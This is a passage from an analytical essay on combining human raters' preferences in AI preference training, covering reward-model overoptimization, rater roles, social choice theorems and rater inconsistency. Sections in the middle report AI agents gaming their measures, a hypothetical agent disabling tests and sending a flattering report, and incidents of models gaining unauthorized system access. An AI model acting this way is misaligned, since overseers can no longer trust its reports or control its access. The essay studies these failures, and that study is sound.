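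The proof shows why growth is so slow. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses and carries no information about any others, so even a perfect method can only find the best of those 2M. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of N random draws lies at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly with N. On the fitted curve, a developer who went from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would need about 1.2 billion to get the same improvement again.

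Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels. They made the judge err at random, more often on close calls, until 33.6% of the labels differed from the accurate ones. Quality still followed the same slow curve as labels were added, although the curve fit the data a little less closely. So a large amount of random error need not change how fast a developer benefits from more labels, though real raters' disagreements may not behave like random error.

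Developers have other remedies for overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines several reward models, partly because building a bigger one isn't always feasible. Aggregation rules for raters aren't among these remedies, and it is hard to see how they could be, because the damage comes from responses that no rater has judged.

### Gaming the measure in 2026

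The gold-model experiments are artificial, and the first of them used GPT-3 models that are now very old. More recent evidence comes from agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Reward hacking is when a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing the task. On *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models tried to change a task's constraints so that they could succeed.

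*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) highlights the difference in exploit rates between DeepSeek-V3 (0.6%) and R1-Zero (13.9%), a related model that had gone through heavy reinforcement learning. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence about one model family and warns against pooling exploit rates from different tests. R1-Zero's rewards came from automatic checks of its answers, not from raters, so a voting rule could not have caused the exploits. But Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks with no recorded exploits. Training a capable agent evidently doesn't have to produce gaming, and a developer who has nearly eliminated it has less reason to put off other problems.

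Still, serious failures continue. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Raters would be unlikely to disagree about whether a model should break into a stranger's computer.

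### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater can also be consistent and careful but still wrong. In an early experiment at OpenAI, people judged short videos to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, and raters rewarded it because it appeared to be grasping the ball.

The same thing can happen when a coding agent works for hours and a rater reads only its final report. Suppose one agent fixes eight of ten bugs and reports the two it missed. Another fixes five and switches off the tests that would have exposed the rest, so its report makes it look perfect.

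A little algebra shows what training does here. On average,

apparent quality = true quality + overestimation − underestimation

where the last two terms are how much raters overrate some work and underrate other work. Compare the agent that is truly best with the agent that looks best, and suppose they differ, with no ties. The second has higher apparent quality and lower true quality. So overestimation minus underestimation must be larger for the second agent. Either its raters overrate more bad work, or they underrate less good work. The first amounts to deception, whether or not anything in the model intends it. The second sounds harmless, but not if the agent gets there by spending its time on progress reports instead of bugs.

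Social choice guarantees do not help with this, and one of them, unanimity, makes it worse. If every rater reads the same misleading report and therefore prefers the second agent, unanimity requires the rule to rank that agent first, and adding more raters who read the same report would not change the result.

Raters can also be wrong about the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers people who judge a single step by what they expect the agent to do next. For example, a rater who overestimates a coding agent's skill may approve its plan to rewrite a program from scratch, even though the agent can't finish the rewrite and a small repair would have been better. Under simplifying assumptions, including noiseless preferences, training produces an agent that takes the steps that would be best for the agent the rater imagined. The theory bounds the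 resulting loss in performance.

Limited views of how a model reaches its answers may become a bigger problem as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who check the model's work by reading its reasoning will see less of what led to the answer.

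### Instructions that leave the answer open

Raters follow instructions as well as their own tastes, and much of what looks like disagreement may come from gaps in those instructions. Suppose a user asks why Einstein failed mathematics at school, which didn't happen. One response corrects the mistake in a sentence, and another also describes Einstein's education. If the instructions only ask for the more helpful response, raters have to decide what helpfulness means, and they may split. One more line in the instructions could settle this prompt and thousands like it, while a voting rule would have to settle each prompt separately.

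According to Lambert, a developer and a data supplier agree on detailed instructions for every task, which outsiders normally don't see. A typical contract costs about $500,000, and the developer throws out much of the first batches while working out what to ask for. Early on, spending money on clearer questions probably does more good than spending it on a better way of counting the answers.

Developers have also stopped relying on raters for many decisions. Anthropic's constitution sets out how its Claude models should act and why, and OpenAI's Model Spec describes the behavior OpenAI wants. In a method known as AI feedback, a developer can give a language model written principles like these, show it two responses, and ask which fits them better. The model's choices then replace some of the human comparisons. A single model applying one written rule need not produce the kind of disagreement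 that four raters had over how to discipline a pet.

Using a constitution doesn't remove the aggregation problem. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself a product of combining people's views on principles, and somebody still has to decide what happens when two principles conflict. But a constitution does change which guarantees matter. If a small team writes it and a model does the labeling, the mathematics of how a loss function combines thousands of raters' judgments applies to much less of the process. The important aggregation may happen when the team argues over what to write.

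Written specifications also leave gaps, sometimes on purpose. When OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, it retired much of the detailed style guidance. It reasoned that more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. That may well be right, but the text alone now settles fewer cases. Lambert adds that outsiders can't check whether a finished model reflects the specification its raters received, because companies keep the data linking the two private.

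The model then has to apply what it learned to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on cases like those in a test of misbehavior. Scores on that test improved, but results on separate audits did not. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better, and cut the model's own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

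This may be the skeptics' best evidence. A developer could run a flawless vote on 10,000 training prompts and get a model that behaves as the voters wished on those prompts and similar ones, but most user requests would be different. The work by Kutasov and colleagues suggests that whether a model applies what it learned to such requests depends on the kind of material it was trained on, and that the voting rule has little to do with it.

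### An error budget

The skeptics' argument is about the size of effects, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose people disagree about the better response on 10% of prompts, and two aggregation rules pick different responses on 20% of those. Switching rules would then change 2% of the model's outputs.

Now suppose the reward model ranks 20% of all pairs the wrong way round. With one pair per prompt, that is 200 errors in 1,000 prompts, so correcting a tenth of them would affect as many prompts as changing the rule.

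Correcting a plain mistake is also more valuable than changing the output on a contested prompt. If 60% of people like the new output better on a contested prompt and 40% like it less, the net gain is 20% of people, whereas correcting a mistake on a prompt where 95% agree has a net gain of 90%.

| | Change the aggregation rule | Remove a tenth of reward-model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts affected, per 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
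| People who prefer the new output | 60% | 95% |
| People who prefer the old output | 40% | 5% |
| Net gain, as a number of prompts on which everyone benefits | 4 | 18 |

In this example, a modest improvement to the reward model does more than four times as much good as changing the rule. But the result depends on the inputs. At MultiPref's 39% rate of disagreement, for instance, changing the rule would affect nearly 8% of outputs.

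The comparison is also rough because a misranked pair doesn't always lead to a bad output. Many errors involve two responses that hardly anyone would distinguish. Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy on comparisons "a proxy for a proxy", since what matters is how the final model behaves. But optimization favors outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores too high, so a few rare mistakes can do far more damage than their share of pairs suggests.

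Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, which is a reason to concentrate on the ranking itself. In their view, the Bradley–Terry model is one of several ways to achieve this. They compared methods in more than 12,000 experimental setups that varied the amount of labeling, its quality and the choice of pairs. But their argument assumes that each response has a true reward, and therefore that a right order exists. If a contested prompt has no right order, as may be the case, a better reward model only reproduces someone's choice of order more faithfully.

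### What would reverse the budget

The table's weakest assumption is that every prompt counts equally. People tend to agree about whether a recipe is easy to follow but disagree about abortion, end-of-life care and who started a war. If the outcome on a contested prompt matters more than 4.5 times as much as on an ordinary one, changing the rule does more good than fixing the errors. That is a reasonable ratio for a question about whether to withdraw a relative's life support.

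It also matters who bears the losses. Random reward-model errors affect everyone occasionally, but under a fixed rule the same 40% of people might lose on one contested prompt after another. An average doesn't show this difference. A group that keeps losing has a complaint that someone who got one bad answer doesn't.

Defenders can add that more data won't remove the effect of the rule, since more data only brings the ranking closer to Borda's. If the other errors fell by half with each generation of models, the 20% in the example would drop to 1.25% after four generations, which is less than the 2% that depends on the rule.

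This is correct but less decisive than it sounds. Error falls slowly along the curve that Aouad and colleagues found, so a developer who relied only on extra comparisons could wait a very long time for the crossover. Larger reward models and better supervision may bring it forward, but better supervision is what the skeptics want to fund.

The money and work involved are probably the more practical consideration, because some changes of rule take almost no effort. If a dataset already holds several votes on each pair, a programmer can switch between raw votes and majority labels in an afternoon. A net gain of 4 for an afternoon's work is a better return than 18 for a $500,000 contract. But if the new rule needs ten raters per prompt where the old one needed one, that advantage disappears. The skeptics' argument is therefore much stronger against guarantees that take a lot of money or work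 to obtain.

### Whether aggregation is premature

A more sweeping version of the objection is that deciding whose values an AI should follow is pointless while nobody can make it follow anyone's. A commenter called Slider, replying to the psychologist Geoffrey Miller's post *AI alignment with humans but with which humans*, compared the question to "arguing where our rocketship should go" before knowing whether it will explode on the launch pad. Another commenter observed that nobody wants an AI that tortures everyone to death, so there is plenty of work people already agree on.

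The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a harsher reply from people who share Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. They compare people who ask "aligned with whom?" to monkeys squabbling over a "poisoned banana".

Miller answered Slider that people inventing rocketships should argue about where they go, especially if most of humanity would enjoy seeing them rain fire on its enemies. Slider conceded that the question would be proper at some point, but insisted that it should not distract from avoiding suicide. So they disagreed mainly about whether one kind of work takes resources from the other. Perhaps 5 to 15 people work on pluralism, many with backgrounds in economics, political theory or law, so the diversion looks small. Researchers can study both problems at once, and most of those who study voting rules would not otherwise be building better reward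 models.

The rocket comparison also assumes that nobody can yet align a model with anyone. But companies already train models that serve many people with conflicting views. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judged in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. The incidents of 2026 make that judgment look generous. If it is even roughly right for everyday use, though, the assumption holds more for future systems than for present ones.

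Carlsmith thinks that even people who expect an AI catastrophe should care whose values an AI follows. One common argument for expecting catastrophe is that extreme optimization of slightly wrong values leads to a worthless outcome. Humans also differ slightly in what they value, and the argument, as people usually state it, applies to those differences too. Anyone convinced by it therefore has reason to worry about which humans the AI follows. Carlsmith is inclined to think that most people's values would turn out tolerable, but that view needs an explanation of why small differences between humans are survivable if small errors in an AI's values are fatal.

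Developers can't postpone the question of how to combine people's judgments indefinitely, because some of the choices come before training. A developer who collects one judgment per prompt, or stores only the winning label, can't count the votes differently later. Where several people have already judged the same response, keeping each person's vote takes almost no extra effort, so even someone convinced that other errors matter more could agree to it.

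## The case that only some questions should be aggregated

Some researchers think preference training involves several different jobs, and that a guarantee from voting theory may be essential to one and pointless in another. One person checks a drug dosage, another guesses what the company would want, and a third speaks for the public, even if they all click the same button. Defenders and skeptics both tend to discuss preference training as a single activity that either needs voting theory or doesn't, which these researchers consider a mistake.

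*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives the fullest version of this view. It distinguishes three roles for raters. Under the extension model, they stand in for the system's designers on cases the designers have no time to judge. Under the evidence model, they supply information about facts or about what a community thinks. Under the authority model, they represent the public in deciding how the system should behave.

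### One harmfulness question in three roles

Suppose ten raters judge whether a reply to the earlier prompt about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet is harmful. The reply lists some ways, and six raters say it is harmful.

If the raters stand in for the designers, the developer should choose people who think like the designers, ask them which judgment best fits company policy, and test them on examples the designers have already labeled. OpenAI did much of this for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and agreeing with them less than 75% of the time counted against an applicant. In this role, the six-to-four split is noise around an answer the designers could give themselves, and taking the majority reduces that noise. If each rater independently matches the designers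 75% of the time, a majority of five matches them about 90% of the time. But if the designers then read the reply and find it harmless, they have no reason to change their minds because of the six votes.

Now suppose the developer wants to know whether following the reply would injure animals or make them aggressive. That is a question of fact, so the developer should look for vets and animal trainers and ask what they think given what they know. Agreement among them is a useful check, because people who are tracking the same fact should converge. Coyne thinks a simple majority may be good enough here, on the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem. If some raters know more than others, though, weighting the votes does better. When raters err independently and neither answer is likelier at the outset, the most accurate rule gives a rater who is right with probability p a weight of

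log(p / (1 − p))

A vet who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and a member of the public who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one vet outvotes five members of the public. If the four raters who saw no harm were all vets and the other six were members of the public, the vets would win by 8.8 to 2.4.

The developer might instead want evidence about public opinion. Then it needs a representative sample, or people who are unusually good at judging what others think. The 60% is itself the finding, and replacing it with a majority label would lose that information. Discarding raters for disagreeing with one another would also be a mistake, since a divided public ought to produce divided answers.

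Under the authority model, the raters form what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". They must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer must agree to be bound by their decision. They vote on whether the system should be able to produce the reply at all. If a majority says no, the developer should block the reply even if it still thinks the reply is harmless, because its reason to comply is the raters' authority, not their likelihood of being right. How to combine the votes is then a question of fairness. Coyne treats majority rule as the usual starting point, particularly when the same people vote on many issues and the losers get other chances to win. But Coyne acknowledges that some philosophers doubt majority rule and that a minority group may have a claim to extra weight.

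### Which guarantees apply to which role

Coyne doesn't go through the axioms one by one, but the distinctions have fairly clear consequences for them.

| Role of the raters | Every vote counts equally | A unanimous view prevails | The majority prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in for designers | Not required | Unless the designers disagree | Useful for reducing noise |
| Informing about facts | Not required, since experts may count for more | Usually, though raters can share an error | Sensible if raters are about equally reliable |
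| Reporting community views | Required, after correcting an unrepresentative sample | Yes | Hides the size of the minority |
| Deciding for the public | Required, unless a group has a claim to extra weight | Yes | The usual default, open to dispute |

This changes what it means when a reward model's scores conflict with the preferences of most of its raters. If InstructGPT's raters were standing in for OpenAI's researchers, nobody was wronged when a score conflicted with the preferences of six out of ten raters. At worst, the score was a poor estimate of what the researchers thought, and the developer should treat it like any other estimation error. If the developer had told the public that a representative panel would decide, the same score would mean that the developer had broken its word. The proof that reward models rank responses by Borda score holds in both cases, but people have a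 complaint about the voting rule itself only in the second.

Not all of these roles can be combined. A developer can't select raters for agreeing with its staff and also claim that they speak independently for the public. Standing in for designers also differs from reporting facts, unless the designers' aim is to get the facts right. Raters can more easily provide evidence and have authority at the same time. Coyne borrows the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts have authority both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

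Real projects have mixed the roles. In 2022 Anthropic mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which looks like a search for independent evidence, but it also discussed hard cases with them in a Slack channel, where its own views could influence theirs. OpenAI told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose idea of harm they should apply. One rater may then apply company policy, while another follows a personal conviction and a third guesses what most people would say. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree. Testing that conjecture would require giving raters the same replies under different instructions. If it is right, some of the recorded disagreement comes from raters answering different questions, which no aggregation rule can fix.

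Developers might also use the language of one role to escape responsibility for another. If a company removes the raters who disagreed with it and then says it deferred to the public, it appears to have handed over responsibility that it still has.

### Sorting questions before counting votes

Coyne advises splitting rating into separate tasks, each with its own raters, instructions and way of combining answers. The design of each task depends mainly on what would make an answer right. Medication dosage has a correct answer, so the developer should treat ratings as evidence of it. Whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music depends on community standards, so the developer should survey the community. There is no independent standard for whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and Coyne leaves that to the designers because the product is theirs. Where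 reasonable people persistently disagree about something that affects everyone, representatives should decide.

One of Coyne's own examples, whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer, shows how hard it can be to sort questions. Coyne grants that there is an objective answer but assigns the question to representatives, because refusing to answer raises issues of democratic legitimacy. Someone could just as reasonably assign it to fact-checkers and object that a vote shouldn't be able to make a chatbot withhold a plain fact. Whoever sorts the question therefore largely determines the outcome. A single model also has to combine the separate tasks, so somebody has to decide how much offensiveness counts against accuracy. Coyne replies by asking again whether designers, evidence or representatives should settle that decision, which is consistent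 but leaves open where the process ends.

A position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Alignment Needs Rule-Class Routing Before Preference Learning* (2026), makes the sorting an official step. It proposes that a developer assign each rule of behavior to one of three classes before collecting any preferences about it:

- Public prohibitions, on which people largely converge, are suitable for aggregation.
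- Rules on which reasonable people disagree become defaults that users can change.
- Rules that protect rights or vulnerable users become fixed constraints, with a way to appeal.

A ban on helping someone build a bomb might belong in the first class, the choice between a religious and a secular reply to grief in the second, and a rule against revealing a private person's address in the third. The developer also has to state who is authorized to classify the questions, which the paper treats as an institutional decision, not a mathematical one.

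The paper agrees with Conitzer and colleagues that alignment involves social choice, but argues that social choice theory "identifies a boundary, not a solution". It reads the theorems of Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite, and Sen as showing that no procedure can combine unrestricted disagreements about values while meeting minimal democratic, strategic and liberty-preserving conditions. It concludes that developers should stop trying to combine preferences on questions that involve such disagreements.

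The theorems do mark a limit, but not the one the paper's argument requires. Arrow's conditions concern the possible patterns of people's rankings, not what the rankings are about. Three friends choosing a restaurant can end up in a Condorcet cycle, while citizens who strongly disagree over the length of a prison sentence may never do so, because Black's result about favorite lengths can apply to prison sentences as well as to responses. So the theorems can't show that prison sentences are unsuitable for a vote or that restaurants are suitable. A developer needs a separate moral argument for putting a question beyond the reach of a majority, for instance that it concerns someone's rights.

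The two proposals also handle contested questions differently. Coyne would send many of them to representatives, and an aggregation rule would then have to combine their votes. The position paper would turn them into user settings and use aggregation only where people largely agree. When nearly everyone agrees, every sensible rule gives the same answer, so a developer who followed the position paper would seldom need a guarantee stronger than unanimity, except perhaps in choosing the defaults, which apply to everyone who never changes the settings.

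### Individual rights against unanimity

The best mathematical support for keeping some questions away from a vote is a theorem about rights in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970). It shows that no rule for choosing among options can satisfy three conditions together. The rule must work for every possible combination of people's rankings. It must never choose an option if everyone prefers another available option. And at least two people must each have a pair of options that they alone decide between, as a person might decide what color to paint their own walls. Unlike Arrow's theorem, this one doesn't require independence of irrelevant alternatives.

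Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it in disgust than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd wants to read it, but would rather see Prude forced to.

| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

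Lewd gets to decide whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does, and would rather read it, which rules out "nobody reads it". Prude gets to decide whether Prude reads it or nobody does, and would rather not read it, which rules out "Prude reads it". Only "Lewd reads it" is left. But both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so unanimity rules out "Lewd reads it" as well, and no option remains.

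The book could be replaced by a setting that lets a chatbot write explicit fiction. If each user controls their own setting, Lewd turns it on and Prude leaves it off, although both would be happier if only Prude's were on. Hardly anyone would think the developer should therefore switch them. Unanimity is the least controversial of the guarantees, yet overriding it looks right here. The unanimous preference comes partly from wishes about how somebody else should live. Sen concluded that liberal values conflict with the unanimity principle. Critics have replied that the theorem misdescribes rights, since people can trade theirs away. Prude might promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, which would satisfy unanimity without violating anyone's rights.

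Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, draws a much broader conclusion from the same theorem. Applying Arrow's and Sen's results to raters, Mishra argues that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", because a democratically trained model will always violate some user's private ethical preferences. For example, a student might not want to encounter language they consider racist, and no vote among raters could guarantee everyone this kind of protection at once. Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for particular groups or tasks rather than one for everybody.

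Disclosure is a good idea whether or not the theorems require it. The Borda rule treats all voters equally and violates only one of Arrow's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which many people would accept giving up. This weakens Mishra's claim, based on Arrow's theorem, that no voting rule can train a model while treating all raters equally. The theorem also doesn't apply if a developer can compare how strongly people feel.

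Sen's theorem is harder to escape by collecting more information, because its conditions depend only on who prefers what. However strongly Prude and Lewd feel, the contradiction remains unless strong feelings can override a right. But the theorem assumes a rule that must work for every profile, including those in which people care a great deal about what others read. The economist Julian Blau showed in 1975 that the conflict arises only from such meddlesome preferences. How often chatbot users have them is an empirical question. Mishra's example doesn't contain the conflict. In it, one rater ranks three statements about a political party in the order "it's complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "it's complicated", "fascist". Choosing "not fascist" respects both of the rights that Mishra assigns, and there is no statement that both raters prefer to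 it.

The proposed remedy of building a separate model for each group doesn't follow either. Sen's theorem applies to groups as small as two people, so a model built for a small group can face the same conflict as a model for everyone. Smaller groups help if their members agree more, but a shared model also avoids the conflict on any question where the whole public agrees. Respecting private preferences doesn't require separate models, because the prompt can include a user's own settings. One model can then avoid certain language with one student and discuss it with another.

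Dai and Fleisig call it naive to conclude from results like Arrow's that democracy based on direct public input is untenable. They argue that the properties a voting method needs depend greatly on the decision. They distinguish preferences that a developer can personalize, such as the best way to explain a math problem, from judgments that have to affect all users, such as the best way to discuss a conspiracy theory. They also cite the political theorist David Miller's view that the Borda rule often works well, but that key moral decisions might call for majority rule.

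*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) formalizes this idea. It stays as close to Arrow's conditions as it can and offers two rules, each of which slightly weakens one of the conditions limiting what may influence the result. The first rule lets the menu of available options matter and suits cases where people's preferences beyond that menu are unknown. The second also counts preferences over options that aren't currently feasible, and the paper recommends it for policymakers because they should consider the whole setting. Preference training usually resembles the first case, since raters see only the responses that a model generated. In the earlier example of five people and three colors, adding green to the list reversed the order of red and blue. On this account, whether that was a defect depends on whether people's opinions of green should count in a choice between red and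 blue.

### Norms in place of preferences

A more radical version of the third position is that a model shouldn't aim at anybody's preferences, combined or not. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are evidence about what people value, and that developers have mistaken the evidence for the goal. The mistake appears to be widespread. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers that builds on their critique, found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in for them.

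The argument starts from what raters do. A rater who marks a reply as less harmful is usually judging how well it meets a standard, not reporting what they would enjoy as a user. Similarly, a dog show judge can score a poodle without wanting to own it. The standard is the target, and the rater's choice is data from which a machine can learn to approximate it.

Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Counting the answers equally is a sensible way to estimate how much people would enjoy the model, but a poor way to decide whether to build it, because the question left out the law and the writers' interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might get a veto. They also point out that if most raters don't notice a certain kind of antisemitic trope, majority voting on harmfulness trains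 the model to treat it as harmless. A developer could instead choose raters from the people most directly affected or, where disagreement is severe, follow the person who objects most strongly. Both methods deliberately abandon equal votes. They might be fairer, or just more accurate, since people who suffer a harm often know more about it.

The formal case for adding up preferences usually relies on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose every person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a utility function U can represent them. Suppose the AI system's preferences satisfy them too, and that it prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. If people also share the same beliefs, the system's utility must be a weighted sum:

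U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

A unanimity guarantee, together with these assumptions about rationality, leads to something close to utilitarianism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumptions. A person choosing between two careers may find neither better without regarding them as equal, in which case no single utility function represents their preferences. The theorem also does not determine the weights, and comparing one person's gain with another's loss requires a moral justification that utility theory can't provide.

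They would instead align each system with norms that suit its role and that its stakeholders have negotiated. Self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, for instance, and a good assistant should help its user without harming others. It should also leave hard personal choices to the user instead of pretending to know which option is best.

One reply, which Halpern and colleagues make about constitutions, is that agreeing on norms is itself a collective choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) observes that moving from comparisons to normative constraints "changes the ballot", but a ballot is still needed. Suppose three groups have to write a rule on whether a model should refuse medical questions, answer with a warning, or answer plainly. If they rank these options in the pattern of the three voters in the earlier example, majorities will cycle over the rule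 just as they would over individual replies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede much of this. They write that society will have to decide collectively what makes a good general-purpose assistant, and they list social choice among the fields that should contribute.

They give several reasons to think that agreement on norms will still be easier. People can discuss a few high-level requirements more easily than thousands of replies, and they don't have to agree how to rank every possible outcome. Where a system hardly affects anyone but its user, people who disagree can use different systems. Where it does affect others, they hope the parties will at least settle on minimal safety standards. If actual negotiation is too slow or costly, a developer could use norms that people would agree to.

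The appeal to hypothetical agreement is the weakest of these, because the developer has to predict what people would accept, and there are no votes that could prove the prediction wrong. Requiring actual agreement on norms that no stakeholder can reasonably reject gives every reasonable stakeholder a veto, and whatever happens if talks fail will favor some of them. For example, a company that may release its model without an agreement has little reason to compromise.

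The claim that norms are easier to discuss is more convincing. Oddly, aggregating views about norms also suits social choice theory better. The classical theorems fit ordinary preference training only after a good deal of adjustment, but a panel of 200 citizens choosing among five draft rules is the situation Arrow had in mind, with a fixed set of voters and a list short enough to rank in full. Some projects already come close to this. In collective constitutional AI, which Coyne discusses, an outside group chosen to be representative selects the principles, and a language model applies them to individual replies.

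## Whether rater disagreement is noise or a difference in values

*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes raters who split over two responses to the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response listed factors to consider in 356 words. The other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Suppose six in ten raters choose the long response.

Suppose six of ten raters prefer the longer of two answers to a prompt about necklaces. Perhaps the other four clicked in a hurry, and nearly everyone would choose the longer answer after reading both carefully. In that case, combining the votes is an estimation problem that any sensible aggregation rule can solve with enough raters, so social choice axioms add little. If instead four people in ten want short answers, the developer has to decide who gets the answer they want. That decision hardly matters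 for necklaces, but it is a political choice when the prompt is about abortion.

The skeptics' case is strongest if most rater disagreement is error, and the defenders' is strongest if most of it reflects different values. Coyne and others who would aggregate judgments on only some questions expect the proportions to vary by question.

### Asking the same rater twice

A little arithmetic separates the two possibilities. Suppose that each time rater *i* sees a pair of responses, they pick A with probability pᵢ. Someone with a firm view has a pᵢ near 1 or 0, and someone with no view has a pᵢ of 0.5. Write m for the average of these probabilities across raters and V for their variance, the average squared distance from m. If the developer picks two raters at random, the chance that one chooses A and the other B is

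2m(1 − m)

A rater who sees the pair twice, and doesn't remember the first answer, gives two different answers with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Since the average of pᵢ² is m² + V, the average of this over all raters is

2m(1 − m) − 2V

The gap between the two rates, 2V, is the part of the disagreement that comes from lasting differences between people. Two populations with the same average show how much it can vary:

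| | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Half the people pick A 90% of the time, the other half 10% | 50% | 18% |

In the indifferent population, no rater has a preference. In the divided population, two randomly chosen raters disagree about 50% of the time, and lasting differences between raters account for 32 of those 50 percentage points. But if each rater answers once, A gets about 500 of 1,000 votes in both populations, and adding raters doesn't help tell them apart. MultiPref has four raters per pair of responses, which is enough to estimate how often raters disagree with each other but not how often they would disagree with themselves if asked again.

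Two experiments from late 2026 did repeat questions, with very different results. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to their own ChatGPT queries, one of which drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had originally called that response much better and 59% when they had called it only slightly better. Two raters choosing between two options disagree at most half the time on average. So if raters in general contradict themselves 32% of the time, lasting differences between them could explain at most 18 of those 50 percentage points, or 36% of the disagreement. But ten people is a small sample, and some of them may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response, which would make this limit too low.

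In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in the opposite order. No repeated rating differed from the first by more than one point, but different people agreed with each other only modestly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning.

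Each of these raters answered consistently, but a lasting disagreement over whether two texts mean the same thing is probably not a difference in values. The raters may differ in how similar two texts must be before they count them as having the same meaning. The arithmetic can separate stable answers from unstable ones, but a stable answer may still reflect a habit or a particular reading of the question.

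### Answers without an opinion

In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who debate how to combine preferences have skipped a step. Before choosing an aggregation rule, or building a model for each user, a developer should check that the raters' answers are preferences at all. The paper borrows from sixty years of research on surveys and decisions to sort answers into four categories:

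- *Non-attitudes* come from raters who hold no opinion but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Their ratings of the same item swing over time, and the developer should discard them or give them less weight.
- *Constructed preferences* are judgments that raters put together on the spot from whatever stands out. They change with the wording, so the developer should ask more carefully.
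- *Measurement artifacts* arise when the task goes wrong, for instance because a rater didn't read the response or took "helpful" to mean "comforting" where others took it to mean "informative". The developer should fix the instructions or screen the raters.
- *Genuine preferences* persist over time and across wordings, and fit the rater's other views and actual choices. These are the ones to train on.

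The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same policy questions at different times. In 1964 he reported that, for many respondents on many issues, the correlation between earlier and later answers was close to zero.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behavior in PRISM, a dataset introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Its participants, from 75 countries, talked with chatbots and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Some participants happened to rate nearly identical exchanges more than once. Among 683 pairs of such ratings, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136, or 20%. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical.

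One participant sent "Hello", got "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A third gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 such cases and judged 25 (57%) to be non-attitudes, 14 (32%) constructed preferences and 4 (9%) measurement artifacts. Only one (2%) looked like a genuine preference, from someone who hadn't quite settled their view.

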